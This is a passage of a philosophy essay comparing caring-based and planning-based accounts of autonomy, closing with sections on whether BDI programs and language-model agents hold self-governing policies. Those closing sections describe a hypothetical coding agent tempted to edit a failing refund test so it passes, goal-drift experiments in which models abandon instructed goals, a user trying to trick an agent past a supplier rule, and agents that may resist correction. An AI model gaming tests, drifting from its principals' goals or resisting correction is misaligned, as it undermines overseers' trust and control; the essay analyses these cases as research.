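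The mixed view can also distinguish Huck from Clara without asking which of them acted better. Huck took his policy from his town, and it gives no weight to Jim, one of the people he cares about most. Because it was formed without Jim in mind, it doesn't resolve a conflict among Huck's cares. If Clara cares about the fugitives as well as her uncle, and adopted her policy knowing that these cares could conflict, then her policy does resolve such a conflict and, unlike Huck's, speaks for the person who holds it. If she had merely taken over her father's policy and never cared about any fugitive, it would have no more authority than Huck's, however admirable it was.

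The mother's case supports Bratman's account, provided that she took account of how much their life together mattered to her when she formed her policy. If her refusal shows that she had badly underestimated this, the policy was a way of deciding between cares she had misjudged. It seems reasonable for the answer to depend on this, though it may be impossible to tell from the outside.

The view has difficulty with dutiful Nora, who has no emotional care for her brother. On the emotional accounts of caring, he therefore can't appear in her sum, and helping him isn't fully her own act. Anyone who finds this absurd has to combine the mixed view with something like Frankfurt's definition of caring.

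The other difficulty concerns weights of zero. Reluctant Nora loves her brother, who has stolen from her for years, and she might resolve to give his requests for money no weight. That policy could surely speak for her, even though it excludes someone she cares about, as Huck's did. The difference has to be that she took her love for her brother into account and set it aside for other things she cares about, such as her daughter's security. Huck didn't take his feelings for Jim into account until he had the letter in front of him, and when he did, he tore it up.

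### Commitment without self-appraisal

*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* offers a different proposal, without the arbitrating policies. It presents a dilemma for theories that make autonomy depend on a person's rational appraisal of herself. If the appraisal is minimal, the theory faces fatal counterexamples. If it is more robust, the theory is too demanding and excludes people we consider autonomous. The paper concludes that no procedure of reflection can confer autonomy. On its account, an autonomous action comes from the agent's substantive commitments, and the motive of care anchors her current desire to her system of value.

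Huck illustrates the second half of the dilemma. Whenever he appraises himself, he finds himself wicked, but he acts from his commitment to Jim anyway. Under a theory that required his approval, his best act would count against him. The woman whose upbringing taught her to defer to her husband illustrates the first half. Even if she examines her motives and approves of every one, we may still doubt that she governs herself.

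Psychology gives a further reason not to rely too much on self-appraisal. Vargas (2018), in *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values*, discusses John Doris's argument that findings in the behavioural and cognitive sciences cast doubt on the reliability of people's reflective self-awareness. This threatens Bratman less than it might seem to, because a policy can guide a person who isn't thinking about it. It doesn't particularly favour commitments either. Doris thinks agency is a product of social and collaborative practices, so he would not look for it in one person's attitudes, whether policies or cares.

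The commitment view has more trouble with where commitments come from. The deferential wife may be deeply committed to pleasing her husband, and if care links her daily wishes to that commitment, it is hard to see why her actions aren't autonomous. Evanston points out that the interests and dispositions a person just happens to have are as much outside her control as the society she was born into. Evanston's remedy is for a person to stay open to feedback about how she has been passive in becoming who she is. But this brings back a kind of self-appraisal, though as an ongoing attitude rather than a one-time test.

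Conflicts between commitments are also a problem. Huck was committed to Jim, but he was also committed to the morality he grew up with, which gave him his whole idea of what a good boy would do. His guilt is some evidence that he cared about it. If both commitments belong to his system of value, he would have acted autonomously whether he lied to the men or told them the truth, because either act would have come from something he was committed to. Avoiding this result requires an account of which commitment took priority for Huck, and the view no longer includes the policies that might have settled that.

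## What holds an agent together over time

Huck's commitments conflict on a single afternoon. Someone can also have no conflict on any given day and still accomplish nothing, because he commits to something different each day. Both accounts claim to explain what this second person lacks.

Frankfurt (2004), in *I. Taking Ourselves Seriously II. Getting It Right*, distinguishes two kinds of order in a person's will. If the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by, his will has "synchronic coherence", but this may last no longer than the act. Caring gives him "diachronic coherence", because someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it. If a woman who cares about playing the piano notices her interest fading, she will try to sustain it, so her later wish to play is partly her own doing. Frankfurt says that if people cared about nothing, they would play no active part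 in how their wills changed over time. A desire could still last for years, but only because nothing had happened to end it.

Caring in this sense unites a person's motives, but it may not unite her actions. The pianist could care about music for forty years and begin a new sonata every week without learning any of them. Bratman, who commented on Frankfurt's lectures in "A Thoughtful and Reasonable Stability", later developed a model of self-governance over time that also covers cases like the pianist's sonatas. In this model, the agent is engaged in planned activity that extends over a period, and she governs herself at each relevant time during it. Her intentions at those times interlock, much as the intentions of people acting together do. One of her ends is also to govern herself over time.

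### The young man who changes his mind

Sartre's young man, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, shows why it isn't enough to govern oneself at each time. Suppose he decides in March to stay, then reconsiders in April and decides to fight. He has learned nothing new, and at both times he regards the two values as *non-comparable*, meaning that neither outweighs the other and they aren't equal either.

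On Bratman's view, the agent seems to govern himself in March and again in April, since each choice accords with something he values and doesn't think is outweighed. But he doesn't govern himself over the whole period from March to April. If he had kept to his first decision, his later intentions would have built on it as he found work near home and filled in the rest of the plan. Instead, he abandons it in April for no reason that he didn't already have in March. Bratman calls this *shuffling*.

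Some changes of plan do not reduce the extent to which a person governs herself over time. A law student may switch from criminal law to tort because she has learned something that gives her conclusive reason to. Keeping to criminal law would then be stubborn, and her plan to take a law degree continues. The young man may also have a higher-level plan that survives, such as a plan to give due regard to duties of loyalty. But he could have kept his lower-level plan too, without acting against anything he stood for, so his shuffling does reduce the extent to which he governs himself over time.

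Frankfurt's kind of coherence doesn't explain what has gone wrong here. The young man loves his mother and his country as much in April as he did in March, and he would have been dismayed if either love had begun to fade. Frankfurt's advice to find out which he loves more won't help if the two loves are non-comparable. He could keep changing his mind until the war ended and still love both.

An agent can carry out a plan without governing itself over time. Ulysses has his men tie him to the mast and sails past the sirens as he intended, but while they sing he struggles to get free. Bratman counts this as successful self-management over time but not as self-governance, because Ulysses is not governing himself when he hears them.

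### Acting together with oneself

Bratman still has to show that continuity of plans is part of self-governance, since a critic could regard it as mere neatness. One argument is that intentions have the function of settling practical matters in a way that supports planned activity over time, and that governing oneself over time consists partly in one's plans continuing to serve this function. (He adapts the second idea from a remark about personal identity by Sydney Shoemaker, not David Shoemaker.) But Bratman doesn't find this conclusive. Someone could reply that an intention has the function of supporting a planned activity only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour that activity, and the young man never thought that about staying with his mother.

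The other argument compares one person at different times with several people acting together. Suppose two sisters carry a piano upstairs. The left column below lists the ways their attitudes fit together, according to Bratman's theory of shared agency. The right column lists the counterparts in his example of someone who decides in advance how to answer certain questions at an interview that evening.

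| Two sisters moving a piano | One person preparing for an interview |
|---|---|
| Each intends that they move it partly by way of the other's intention. | In the morning she intends to act by way of the intention she will have that evening. In the evening she intends to follow through on the morning's. |
| Each intends to respond to the other, so that their detailed plans fit together. | She intends the details she adds in the evening to fit those she worked out in the morning. |
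| Each correctly believes that each keeps her intention only if the other does. | She forms the intention because she expects to keep it. In the evening she may know that she has it only because she formed it earlier. |
| Each believes that they will succeed if both keep to it. | At both times she believes that she will succeed if she keeps to it. |
| All this is out in the open between them. | She is in a position to know all this about herself. |

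The likeness is only partial, because the sisters can affect each other's actions, while nothing the candidate does in the evening can affect what she did in the morning. This is why Bratman rejects Edward McClennen's idea of a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. The morning self won't be there in the evening to respond if the evening self breaks the bargain. The generations who build a cathedral are a closer comparison. Bratman thinks it is a helpful metaphor to say that the candidate acts together with herself, but he doesn't think she is literally several agents.

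The comparison shows that planned activity has a kind of unity that people recognise and value elsewhere, but not that this unity is enough for self-governance, because the unwilling addict has it too. When he withdraws cash at five to pay the dealer at six, his intentions interlock as well as the candidate's. Bratman can accept this, since the addict doesn't govern himself at five or at six and so doesn't meet another of the model's requirements.

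### One glass

Marta expects to be tempted at a party tonight. This morning she thinks, in light of what matters to her, that drinking heavily would be a bad idea, and she resolves to have one glass. She knows that by ten o'clock she will think it better to drink more, and that if she does, she will regret it tomorrow. If she keeps her resolution at ten, she acts against what she then thinks best, which normally counts as a failure of self-governance. If she gives in, she breaks the continuity of her plans. Either way, she seems to fail to govern herself over time, yet willpower seems to be a central case of such self-governance.

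Sometimes she can avoid the problem. She might bet a friend fifty pounds that she will stop at one glass, which gives her a new reason to stop, or she might manage not to reconsider. But Bratman thinks that people often do reconsider without a bet to protect them and still hold firm. Noticing that her view at ten is out of line with her views before and after may not lead her to correct it, because at ten she thinks those other views are mistaken. This reasoning would also ignore her *resolution*, and it wouldn't help Sartre's young man, whose evaluation never changes.

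Bratman therefore argues that Marta needs a further end, that of governing herself over time. He infers that she has it, perhaps only implicitly, because it best explains how willpower can be self-governed. Jordan Howard Sobel had suggested a liking for steadfastness, but then Marta would be giving up her wine just for mental tidiness, and Bratman thinks governing herself over time is worth wanting in a way that tidiness isn't. Thomas Kelly has defended the end of redeeming one's past actions so that they won't have been in vain, but Marta has only made a decision and has no such actions to redeem yet.

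This end bears on a choice only when Marta is already carrying out a plan and her standpoint, *with this end included*, would support continuing it. It differs from the end of governing herself as much as possible, which would count against taking naps.

Suppose that at ten o'clock Marta's evaluation gives drinking more a score of 8 and stopping a score of 5. If the end would add 4 to stopping when it applied, stopping would reach 9 and accord with her standpoint as well as her plan. The end therefore applies, and she can stop without acting against her standpoint. Her evaluation can now change too, because she evaluates her options in light of what matters to her, which her standpoint shapes. But if the end would add only 2, stopping would reach 7 and drinking would still score higher. Stopping would not be self-governed even with that support, so the end doesn't apply. Marta drinks, and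 although she may be governing herself at ten o'clock, she hasn't governed herself over the day.

Whether the end counts can depend, without paradox, on what would happen if it did count. A small party in parliament could similarly have a rule of backing a bill whenever its votes would be enough to pass it.

The same end gives Sartre's young man some reason to stay with his mother, though it may not settle the matter. Two non-comparable options can remain non-comparable even when there is an extra consideration in favour of one. If a neighbour offered him a little money to stay, for example, he would probably be as torn as before. Bratman claims only that keeping to the decision can be part of how the young man governs himself over time, and that shuffling between the options is a breakdown in that self-governance.

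### The toxin and later regret

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle may show that this end is too powerful. A billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will be in his account by morning, and he can keep it without drinking the toxin. Kavka doubted that a rational person could form the intention on these terms. Bratman supposes that the man does form it, receives the money, and must decide that afternoon whether to drink.

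If we score leaving the toxin at 0 and a day's illness at −3, and the end of self-governance again adds 4, then drinking scores 1 and the man should drink, which seems absurd. Bratman could say that the end of self-governance never matters as much as avoiding the illness, but he sees no principled way to say this when that end sometimes matters more than the wine.

Bratman looks instead at what each person will think of the decision afterwards, given what they believed when they made it. The day after the party, Marta won't regret stopping, and she would have regretted drinking. The man will regret drinking the toxin. Bratman takes each plan to extend, at least implicitly, to this later time, which he calls "plan's end", so the person's later attitude has to fit with the earlier ones. If Marta stops, she acts together with herself that morning and the next day, whereas the man, if he drinks,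 acts together with himself at midnight but not the day after.

So anticipated regret determines whether the 4 counts at all, rather than being subtracted from it. Since the man expects to regret drinking the toxin, drinking it wouldn't be part of governing himself over time. The score for drinking stays at −3, and he pours the toxin away.

Bratman's answer depends on where a plan ends. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants, but knows that his ideals may fade. Suppose he is sure that they will, and that at fifty he will regret the gift. If his plan extends to that age, then giving away the land is not part of governing himself over time, which can't be right if he is as convinced a socialist as ever when he inherits. Bratman can say that this plan ends with the gift. But then the other man might say that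 his plan ends with the last swallow, and Bratman needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

Seidman's view that an intention is firmer when it serves something the person cares about could distinguish the Russian from the man in the toxin case without relying on how either will feel later. When the Russian signs away his land, his intention serves his concern for the peasants. Once the money is in the bank, the other man's intention to drink the toxin serves nothing he cares about, since he keeps the money whether or not he drinks. This also suggests that the regret results from what is wrong with drinking the toxin and doesn't explain it.

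### Whether the model depends on caring

In Bratman's model an end, and not just a plan or a policy, now helps to hold people to their resolutions. A caring theorist might argue that this makes the model depend on caring:

1. Self-governed resistance to temptation requires the end of governing oneself over time.
2. An end is a non-instrumental concern.
3. Such a concern is a form of caring or depends on caring.
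4. Therefore self-governed resistance to temptation requires caring.

The second premise is Bratman's own rough definition. He adds that people often have several ends while knowing they can't achieve them all, but that they can't rationally have intentions like that. Seidman distinguishes caring from intention in the same way, so ends already look more like cares than policies.

The first premise is too strong, because Bratman's conditions are again meant only to be sufficient. Marta might care about being fit to take her son swimming tomorrow. On Frankfurt's account, if she noticed at ten that she cared less about this than she had at breakfast, she would regard the change as a lapse and try to revive her concern, perhaps by imagining her son's face when she cancelled. She could then stop at one glass without ever thinking about governing herself. This example refutes the premise, but it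 hardly helps Bratman, since caring now explains her willpower directly. He can object that this explanation leaves out her resolution. She would have had the same reason to stop if she had made no resolution that morning, and he wants to explain why making one matters.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what caring is. Frankfurt wouldn't count every non-instrumental desire as caring, and his example is an idle wish to flick away a crumb. Marta's end can't be like that wish. If she were content to lose it, she might lose it when someone opened a second bottle, and it wouldn't protect her. Bratman says that the end "stands guard" against instability, and that it must be sufficiently important to the agent to support willpower. So she has to want the end to last, which is caring in Frankfurt's sense. Bratman could accept this with little change to his account, because a commitment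 to a desire is already close to one of his policies.

On the emotional accounts, the premise is false. Imagine that Marta keeps nearly all her resolutions, for no further purpose. When she fails, she notes what went wrong and avoids that sort of party. She has a non-instrumental concern with governing herself, but she isn't disposed to feel pride, shame or relief about it, so on Shoemaker's, Jaworska's and Helm's accounts she doesn't care about it.

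The model relies on regret to explain why the man shouldn't drink the toxin. Regret is ordinarily painful, but the test seems to need only what a person would conclude when she looked back at her decision, and the unfeeling Marta can conclude that she decided badly. Most people want to see their plans through because they love their children or their work, so Marta's end might still depend on emotional caring about other things, but nothing in the model requires this.

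Bratman thinks a person can govern herself at a single time if her particular concerns guide her, even when these don't include a concern with self-governance. He thinks she needs the further end of governing herself over time because her evaluations change and some of her plans have to survive the change.

### Whether more connection means more authority

Bratman argues from personal identity that policies have authority partly because they connect a person's attitudes over time. A caring theorist can use this argument against him. A policy about reasons connects what someone decides on Monday with how he deliberates and acts on Friday. On Seidman's account, caring does this too, and it also connects the person's worry on Monday with his relief on Friday, and both emotions with his beliefs. If authority comes from connecting a person's attitudes over time, caring should have more authority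 than a policy.

A policy's generality is also not enough to hold an agent together over time. Seidman describes a man who has intended since childhood to marry someone and now intends to marry Susan. The older intention is more general, but it may be no more stable, and he may care less about marrying someone than about marrying Susan.

But an attitude that connects more of a person's life doesn't necessarily have more authority to represent where that person stands. Viktor has been ashamed of his accent for thirty years. The shame affects which jobs he applies for, whom he calls, what he believes people say about him after he leaves, and how he feels at the end of every party. Last year he adopted a policy of giving no weight to how he sounds. The shame connects far more of his life than the policy does, but the policy better represents where he stands.

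A caring theorist may answer that Viktor is ashamed because he cares about other people's respect. But then he resembles reluctant Nora, who would take a pill to stop caring about her brother, and it is no clearer that his caring represents his own point of view. The example also raises a problem for Bratman, who has to explain why a policy needs any connection at all if more connection doesn't give it more authority. Perhaps a policy must shape enough of someone's life to be more than a whim, and beyond that its authority depends on its role in settling what counts as a reason.

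### Leaving one life for another

Millgram thinks philosophers have overestimated how unified people are and how unified they should want to be. He calls human beings *serial hyperspecializers*. They become extremely specialised for one way of life, and when it fails or bores them they can retrain for another. Someone might be a philosopher, then a party journalist, then a media consultant. Policies work well within each way of life because it is fairly stable and has its own standards of success. A philosopher may have a policy of letting a well-known ranking of departments override everything else when it is relevant, but that policy is no use to her as a journalist. In Millgram's terms, people are *segmented* agents. Each segment of their lives has roughly its own organising policies, and usually no plan or policy connects one segment to the next.

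His main example is a Jewish professor of philosophy in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's self-governing policies include taking his old supervisor's advice, ignoring outlandish rumours, and keeping politics out of his career decisions. He loses his post, has to wear a star, and hears rumours about what happens to people after their arrest, but his supervisor tells him that times are bound to get better. He ought to drop his policies at once and leave the country, but under those policies none of the evidence for leaving counts as a reason to go.

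On Bratman's account, a person can revise each policy on the basis of others and eventually replace them all. Millgram objects that people are sometimes wrong "all the way down", even about what would be a good reason to change their minds. If the professor drops his policies without relying on any other policy, Bratman's account doesn't explain how the decision can be his own, even though he may never have thought for himself so completely.

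The professor doesn't have a more general policy that would have saved him, such as stopping to think again in an emergency. Millgram argues that even if each situation has some policy that would handle it, there may be no single policy that would handle them all. Researchers in artificial intelligence looked for something similar in the 1980s, when they tried to produce intelligent behaviour from systems of rules, but the field abandoned the approach.

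Bratman's later model allows a better reply. A higher-level plan can survive the failure of lower-level plans, as the law student's did. Even when no plan survives, a person may still govern himself at the time, although he breaks with his past. Bratman ends by quoting Sartre on how an old project can collapse in the light of a new one that "rises on its ruins". But this doesn't explain what guides the professor after he has dropped his old policies and before he has formed new ones. Bratman could say that the professor is guided by one of his other ends, such as keeping his daughters safe. That seems right, but having that end sounds very much like caring about them.

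Caring explains this case better. On the emotional accounts, the professor is disposed to fear for his daughters, and a rumour can frighten him even though he has a policy of giving rumours no weight. Millgram wants a theory on which people can govern themselves by responding to what they observe, even when their policies leave no room for it. He mentions boredom and frustration as signals of this kind, and fear for someone one loves seems to be another. If the professor flees because he is terrified for his daughters, his decision comes from a care that was his before the change and will be his after it. He will then need plans for visas and for a language to teach in, but planning explains how he builds his new life better than it explains why he leaves.

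Still, caring doesn't guarantee that someone will notice in time. Millgram cites a memoir by a man whose father had a prosperous business in one of the Baltic states before the war and passed up chances to emigrate. The father compared himself to a monkey that reaches into a cage for a banana and is trapped because it won't let go and can't pull its fist back through the bars. He and his wife did not survive the war. He presumably loved his family as much as those who fled loved theirs.

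Caring explains much less when the agent stops caring. Suppose Ingrid has been bored by philosophy for six years. On Frankfurt's account, if she cares about philosophy, she will treat her boredom as a lapse and try to revive her interest. Bratman's goal of self-governance would favour finishing the book she has planned. Millgram thinks she may do better to leave, forget most of what she knew, and take up something that interests her. Even if she says afterwards that she didn't really choose to do this and it just happened, on his view she could still have acted rationally and autonomously.

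People say the same about affairs and drunken insults, so Millgram needs a way to tell Ingrid's departure from a lapse, which he admits he doesn't yet have. Boredom isn't enough, since parents are often bored while looking after their children and would be wrong to leave. Caring can provide part of the answer if Ingrid's boredom troubles her because of something else she cares about, such as working problems out with other people, which she could do just as well in a hospital or a law firm. But perhaps nothing she cares about survives the change, and then neither her cares nor her plans connect the philosopher with the person she becomes. Millgram thinks this needn't be a loss, just as it isn't one for a butterfly that has nothing in common psychologically with the caterpillar it was.

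## Whether AI agents with stored plans have self-governing policies

Bratman's theory of plans explains how creatures with limited time and attention manage to act sensibly. Software that has to act before it has finished calculating has the same problem, so programmers have also used the theory to design programs. Some of these programs store plans, keep to them, and return to them after an interruption. We can read the plans in their files, which we can't do with Ruth or Samuel, but it is harder to tell whether the programs have any self-governing policies.

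### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes the parts such an agent would need. Suppose a robot has adopted a plan to fetch a certain book by noon. One component generates ways to do this, such as going to the library or a bookshop, and another detects opportunities unrelated to the plan. A filter discards options incompatible with the robot's existing plans, and the robot weighs the rest. An override lets some incompatible options through, so if the fire alarm sounds, the robot will consider leaving the building without the book. Because it never considers the other incompatible options, it will occasionally miss one it would have preferred, as the man at the theatre missed the string quartet.

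The design also separates the plans an agent has adopted from the recipes it merely knows. The robot may know how to borrow a book without planning to borrow one.

According to *Planning Agents*, the first working program of this kind was the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set out a simplified version of it. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. The program's beliefs are its data about the world, its desires are its objectives, and its intentions are the courses of action it has selected. Rao and Georgeff argue that it needs intentions for much the same reason that people do. A program that recalculated at every step would have too little time to act, and one that never reconsidered would miss changes that mattered. The program repeats this cycle:

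1. It reads the latest events and generates a list of options.
2. It selects some of the options and adds them to its intentions.
3. If an intention calls for an action now, it performs the action.
4. It collects any new events from outside.
5. It drops the desires and intentions that it has fulfilled, and those that have become impossible.

In practice the program stores each intention as a stack of plans. Rao and Georgeff's main application was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, in which each arriving aircraft had its own agent. If an aircraft has to land at 19:00 and must pass a certain point at 18:52 to do so, the agent places the second goal on top of the first. If the aircraft must slow down to pass the point on time, the agent places that goal on top of the second. The agent always works on the top entry. Once the aircraft has slowed down, the agent removes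 that entry and returns to the one below. The stack thus keeps each goal while the agent works on the goals that serve it, and it records which goal serves which.

Another agent in OASIS decided the order of landing. It kept to its decision until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind didn't reopen the question if every aircraft could still keep to its time. This closely matches what Bratman means by the stability of intentions. But people decided how stable the intentions would be. Rao and Georgeff describe a *blindly committed* agent, which refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A *single-minded* agent will drop a commitment when its beliefs change, and an *open-minded* one will also do so when its desires change. They leave the choice between these types to the user. People usually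 wrote the recipes too. According to *Planning in BDI Agents*, this was because BDI languages relied on ready-made recipes instead of planning from scratch.

These programs have states that serve many of the functions of intentions, but they don't seem to have self-governing policies. The agent that ordered the landings compared possible orders using a cost function that weighted various considerations. But the cost function was part of how the program worked, not one of the intentions it could drop or had to keep consistent with the others. Ruth, by contrast, could reconsider her policy of giving revenge no weight.

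### A language model in a loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call it *stateless* because it keeps no record of one exchange for the next. The software around the model, its scaffold, supplies that record. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, lists the usual additions as tools, a lasting memory, and a loop that lets the system set subgoals, act, check the results and continue.

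A coding agent might have separate files for its instructions, plan, and notes. The scaffold puts these into the model's *context*, the text the model receives. The model then produces a request, such as to open a file or run a program. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold stops it.

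A BDI program has separate procedures for listing options, choosing among them and updating its intentions. In a simple scaffold, the model does all of this while producing text. Bratman and colleagues' filter would automatically block an option incompatible with the agent's existing plans, whereas a plan file keeps such an option out only if having the file in context makes the model less likely to pursue that option.

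### Three sessions

Imagine Priya, who runs a theatre's ticket website, asks a coding agent to move the site's payments from an old software library to a new one. Her instructions include two standing rules. The agent must ask before deleting a test, a short program that checks whether the code gives the right result. When a test fails, the agent must give no weight to how quickly it could finish the step.

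On Monday the scaffold loads the files. The plan has four steps: find every use of the old library, replace each one, get refunds working, and run all the tests. The agent finds eleven uses, lists them in the plan file, and marks the first step as done. It then adds eleven smaller steps under the second. It also finds an update that would fix most of the old library's faults, but it doesn't compare the two libraries again, because the plan already specifies the new one.

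The entry about replacing the old library works like an intention here. Because of it, the agent works out how to replace the library, fills in the details, and doesn't consider an attractive alternative. Being in a file isn't enough to give the entry this role. If the agent had ignored the file, the plan would have been what Bratman and colleagues call a recipe, not a plan the agent had adopted.

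On Tuesday a refund test fails. A customer who paid £40 should get £40 back, but the new code returns £39.99. The agent could look for the error or edit the test to accept £39.99. Suppose editing the test scores 6 for speed and 0 for accuracy, while looking for the error scores 1 for speed and 3 for accuracy. Editing has the higher total, 6 to 4. Priya's second rule sets the weight of speed to zero, so looking for the error now scores higher, 3 to 0. The agent finds that the code was rounding the price of each ticket and corrects it.

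Both of Priya's rules work like policies. The rule about deleting tests concerns what to do, but the rule about speed resembles a self-governing policy because it concerns what the agent should count as a reason.

By Wednesday the scaffold has cleared the context, and only the files remain. The agent reads "refund rounding fixed, partial refunds next" in the notes and starts on partial refunds. If it had taken the shortcut on Tuesday and noted that it had updated the test, Wednesday's context would have contained both the rule and a record that the agent had broken it.

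It was also Priya, not the plan, who started Wednesday's session. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that most current agents act only when prompted by an outside event, such as a request or a schedule. By contrast, a woman who intends to sail in June will usually notice for herself that June has come. Some agents come closer to this than Priya's. Yao mentions OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps a memory between sessions and runs at scheduled intervals.

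### Goals, rules and training

A self-governing policy has to give considerations a role in deliberation, and entries on a goal stack do not. "Get refunds working" sets a goal but doesn't specify what should count as a reason for pursuing it one way or another. Such entries are at most first-order plans. Being at the head of the plan doesn't make an entry a self-governing policy because, as Watson pointed out about desires, position in a hierarchy gives an attitude no authority. Priya could add an entry about how much speed should count, but that would just be a written rule stored in a different file.

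Written rules like the one about speed do have the right sort of content. Weightings that come from training may have it too. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) mentions two methods that build principles into a model itself. One trains the model on people's preferences. The other, Constitutional AI, has the model criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, then trains it on the results. After such training, a model might be inclined to give accuracy great weight, even if no file mentions accuracy.

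In one way, a trained weighting is the most promising candidate, because children also acquire many of their values before they can state them. But an inclination to weigh things in a certain way isn't yet an intention to do so. Such a weighting may be closer to one of Bratman's quasi-policies, such as the ideal of citizenship.

### Whether the instruction does the work

A policy is effective only if it explains why the agent deliberates as it does. One test is to keep an instruction the same, change the context around it, and see whether the agent still follows it.

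Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models released in 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The researchers then used news articles and emails to press the agent towards the other goal, without ever ordering it to change. They ran every setting twenty times with different random choices and scored *goal drift* from 0 to 1 by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into shares that suited its assigned goal without pressure, and 60 per cent with it, scored 0.2.

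When the instructions merely stated the goal of profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With the goal of cutting emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A stronger version of the profit instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal, to be pursued while "completely ignoring emissions". This is in effect a rule that gives one consideration a weight of zero. Such additions significantly reduced drift in all four models. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

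The same researchers also tested something like a goal stack. They told agents to pursue a temporary goal, such as making profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then to return to their original goal of cutting emissions. The longer the agents had spent on the temporary goal, the more they drifted afterwards. A BDI program would have removed the finished goal from the stack and returned to the original one, but a language model has to pick up the original goal from a context that now contains a long record of pursuing the temporary one.

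Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using ten runs for each setting. Their drift score at each step is 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*)/*T*, where *S* is the money in shares that suit the goal, *M* is the money in shares that don't, and *T* is the total. If *S* is 70 per cent of the total and *M* is 30 per cent, the score is 0.3. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at or close to zero for all thirty steps.

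The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, with its thirty-step record of drift in their context. The instructions still set profit as the goal. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued profit.

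In another test, a model pursued profit for fifteen steps. The researchers then told it to minimise emissions instead, but left the model's own record in place. Both GPT-5 models, both versions of Gemini and the reasoning version of Claude switched goals. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude kept pursuing profit.

In the two tests, Qwen's conduct changed when only the record changed, but not when only the instruction changed. This is fairly clear evidence that in these settings the instruction was not effective in Bratman's sense. GPT-5.1 followed the instruction both times. Whether a written rule is effective therefore depends on the model and on what else is in its context. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better.

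The results also bear on the note that Priya's agent might have left on Tuesday about changing the test. A record of breaking a rule can make the next run that reads it less likely to follow the rule. But Menon and colleagues passed on a long record, while Priya's agent would pass on only one line of notes after its context was cleared, so the effect might be much smaller. They also ran a similar test in a simulated emergency room and concluded that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

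One of their tests bears more directly on the weightings a model acquires in training. The main instructions set profit as the goal, and the user immediately afterwards asked for lower emissions, so the model had to give one source more weight than the other. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the main instructions in every run, whereas Gemini and standard Claude nearly always followed the user. After the GPT models, Qwen followed the main instructions most often, although it had readily taken up the drift in the other test. It evidently gave the main instructions considerable weight when another instruction openly contradicted them, and much less when the pressure came from a record of past actions. If Qwen had a general policy of putting its main instructions first, that policy would have applied in both tests.

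### Looking up the rules

In an April 2026 study using a supply-chain system for supermarkets, Bandara and colleagues tried to make rules effective by having agents consult them before acting. Software adds the relevant rules to the model's instructions before each call. The agent states what it intends to do, reviews the rules, reasons about whether they allow the action, and then proceeds, corrects itself or refers the matter to a person.

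The agents faced four scenarios, each run ten times in different wordings. In one, an agent tries to place a $45,000 order, but orders above $10,000 need a person's approval. In another, a user tries to trick an agent into contacting a supplier that isn't on the approved list. The agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and consulting the rules added about 0.65 seconds to each action.

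Bandara and colleagues report that all 19 referrals to a person were correct, but 20 runs called for a referral, so the agent did not refer one large order. In both failed runs, the agent retrieved the right rules but then reasoned to the wrong answer. The study compares the system's speed with and without the rules, but not its accuracy, so it is hard to say how much of the 95 per cent accuracy is due to the rules. All 40 runs also came from a single retail workflow.

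Even a score of 100 per cent would not have shown self-governance. Most of the rules concern actions, not reasons. An exception is the rule that a person must approve any substitute when a supplier fails, whatever the order's value. This rule gives the order's value a weight of zero. But a clerk who checked the company manual before every order could follow it perfectly without having any view on how much an order's value should count.

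Bandara and colleagues call their method internalised governance because the rules enter into the agent's reasoning instead of blocking its actions from outside. This makes the rules more like policies about deliberation. But the researchers also say there is "no genuine internalization", because the agent works from newly supplied text each time and keeps no memory of the rules between sessions.

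### Endorsement and usefulness

The remaining conditions are harder to test because they depend on how the agent holds a rule, not just on whether it complies.

A self-governing policy has to endorse its own effectiveness. Priya could easily add a sentence to the rule about speed saying that the rule is good and should guide the agent's reasoning. That would be weak evidence, because a rule that no agent had ever followed could contain the same sentence. It would be better evidence if the agent monitored the rule's influence. Suppose that on Thursday, without any prompting, the agent noticed that it had chosen a repair for its speed, reopened the question, and added a note to help later runs avoid the same mistake. The rule would then be supporting its own role in the agent's deliberation.

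Even this would be inconclusive, since the agent may have learned in training to check its work against any instructions it receives. Priya could also let it rewrite its own rules and see whether it kept the one about speed, but it might keep that rule only because it had learned not to tamper with instructions. Refusing to give up an old goal isn't good evidence either. Standard Claude went on pursuing profit after the instructions changed, but it may just have been continuing a pattern. Developers also have a reason to limit this kind of firmness, since Menon and colleagues point out that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

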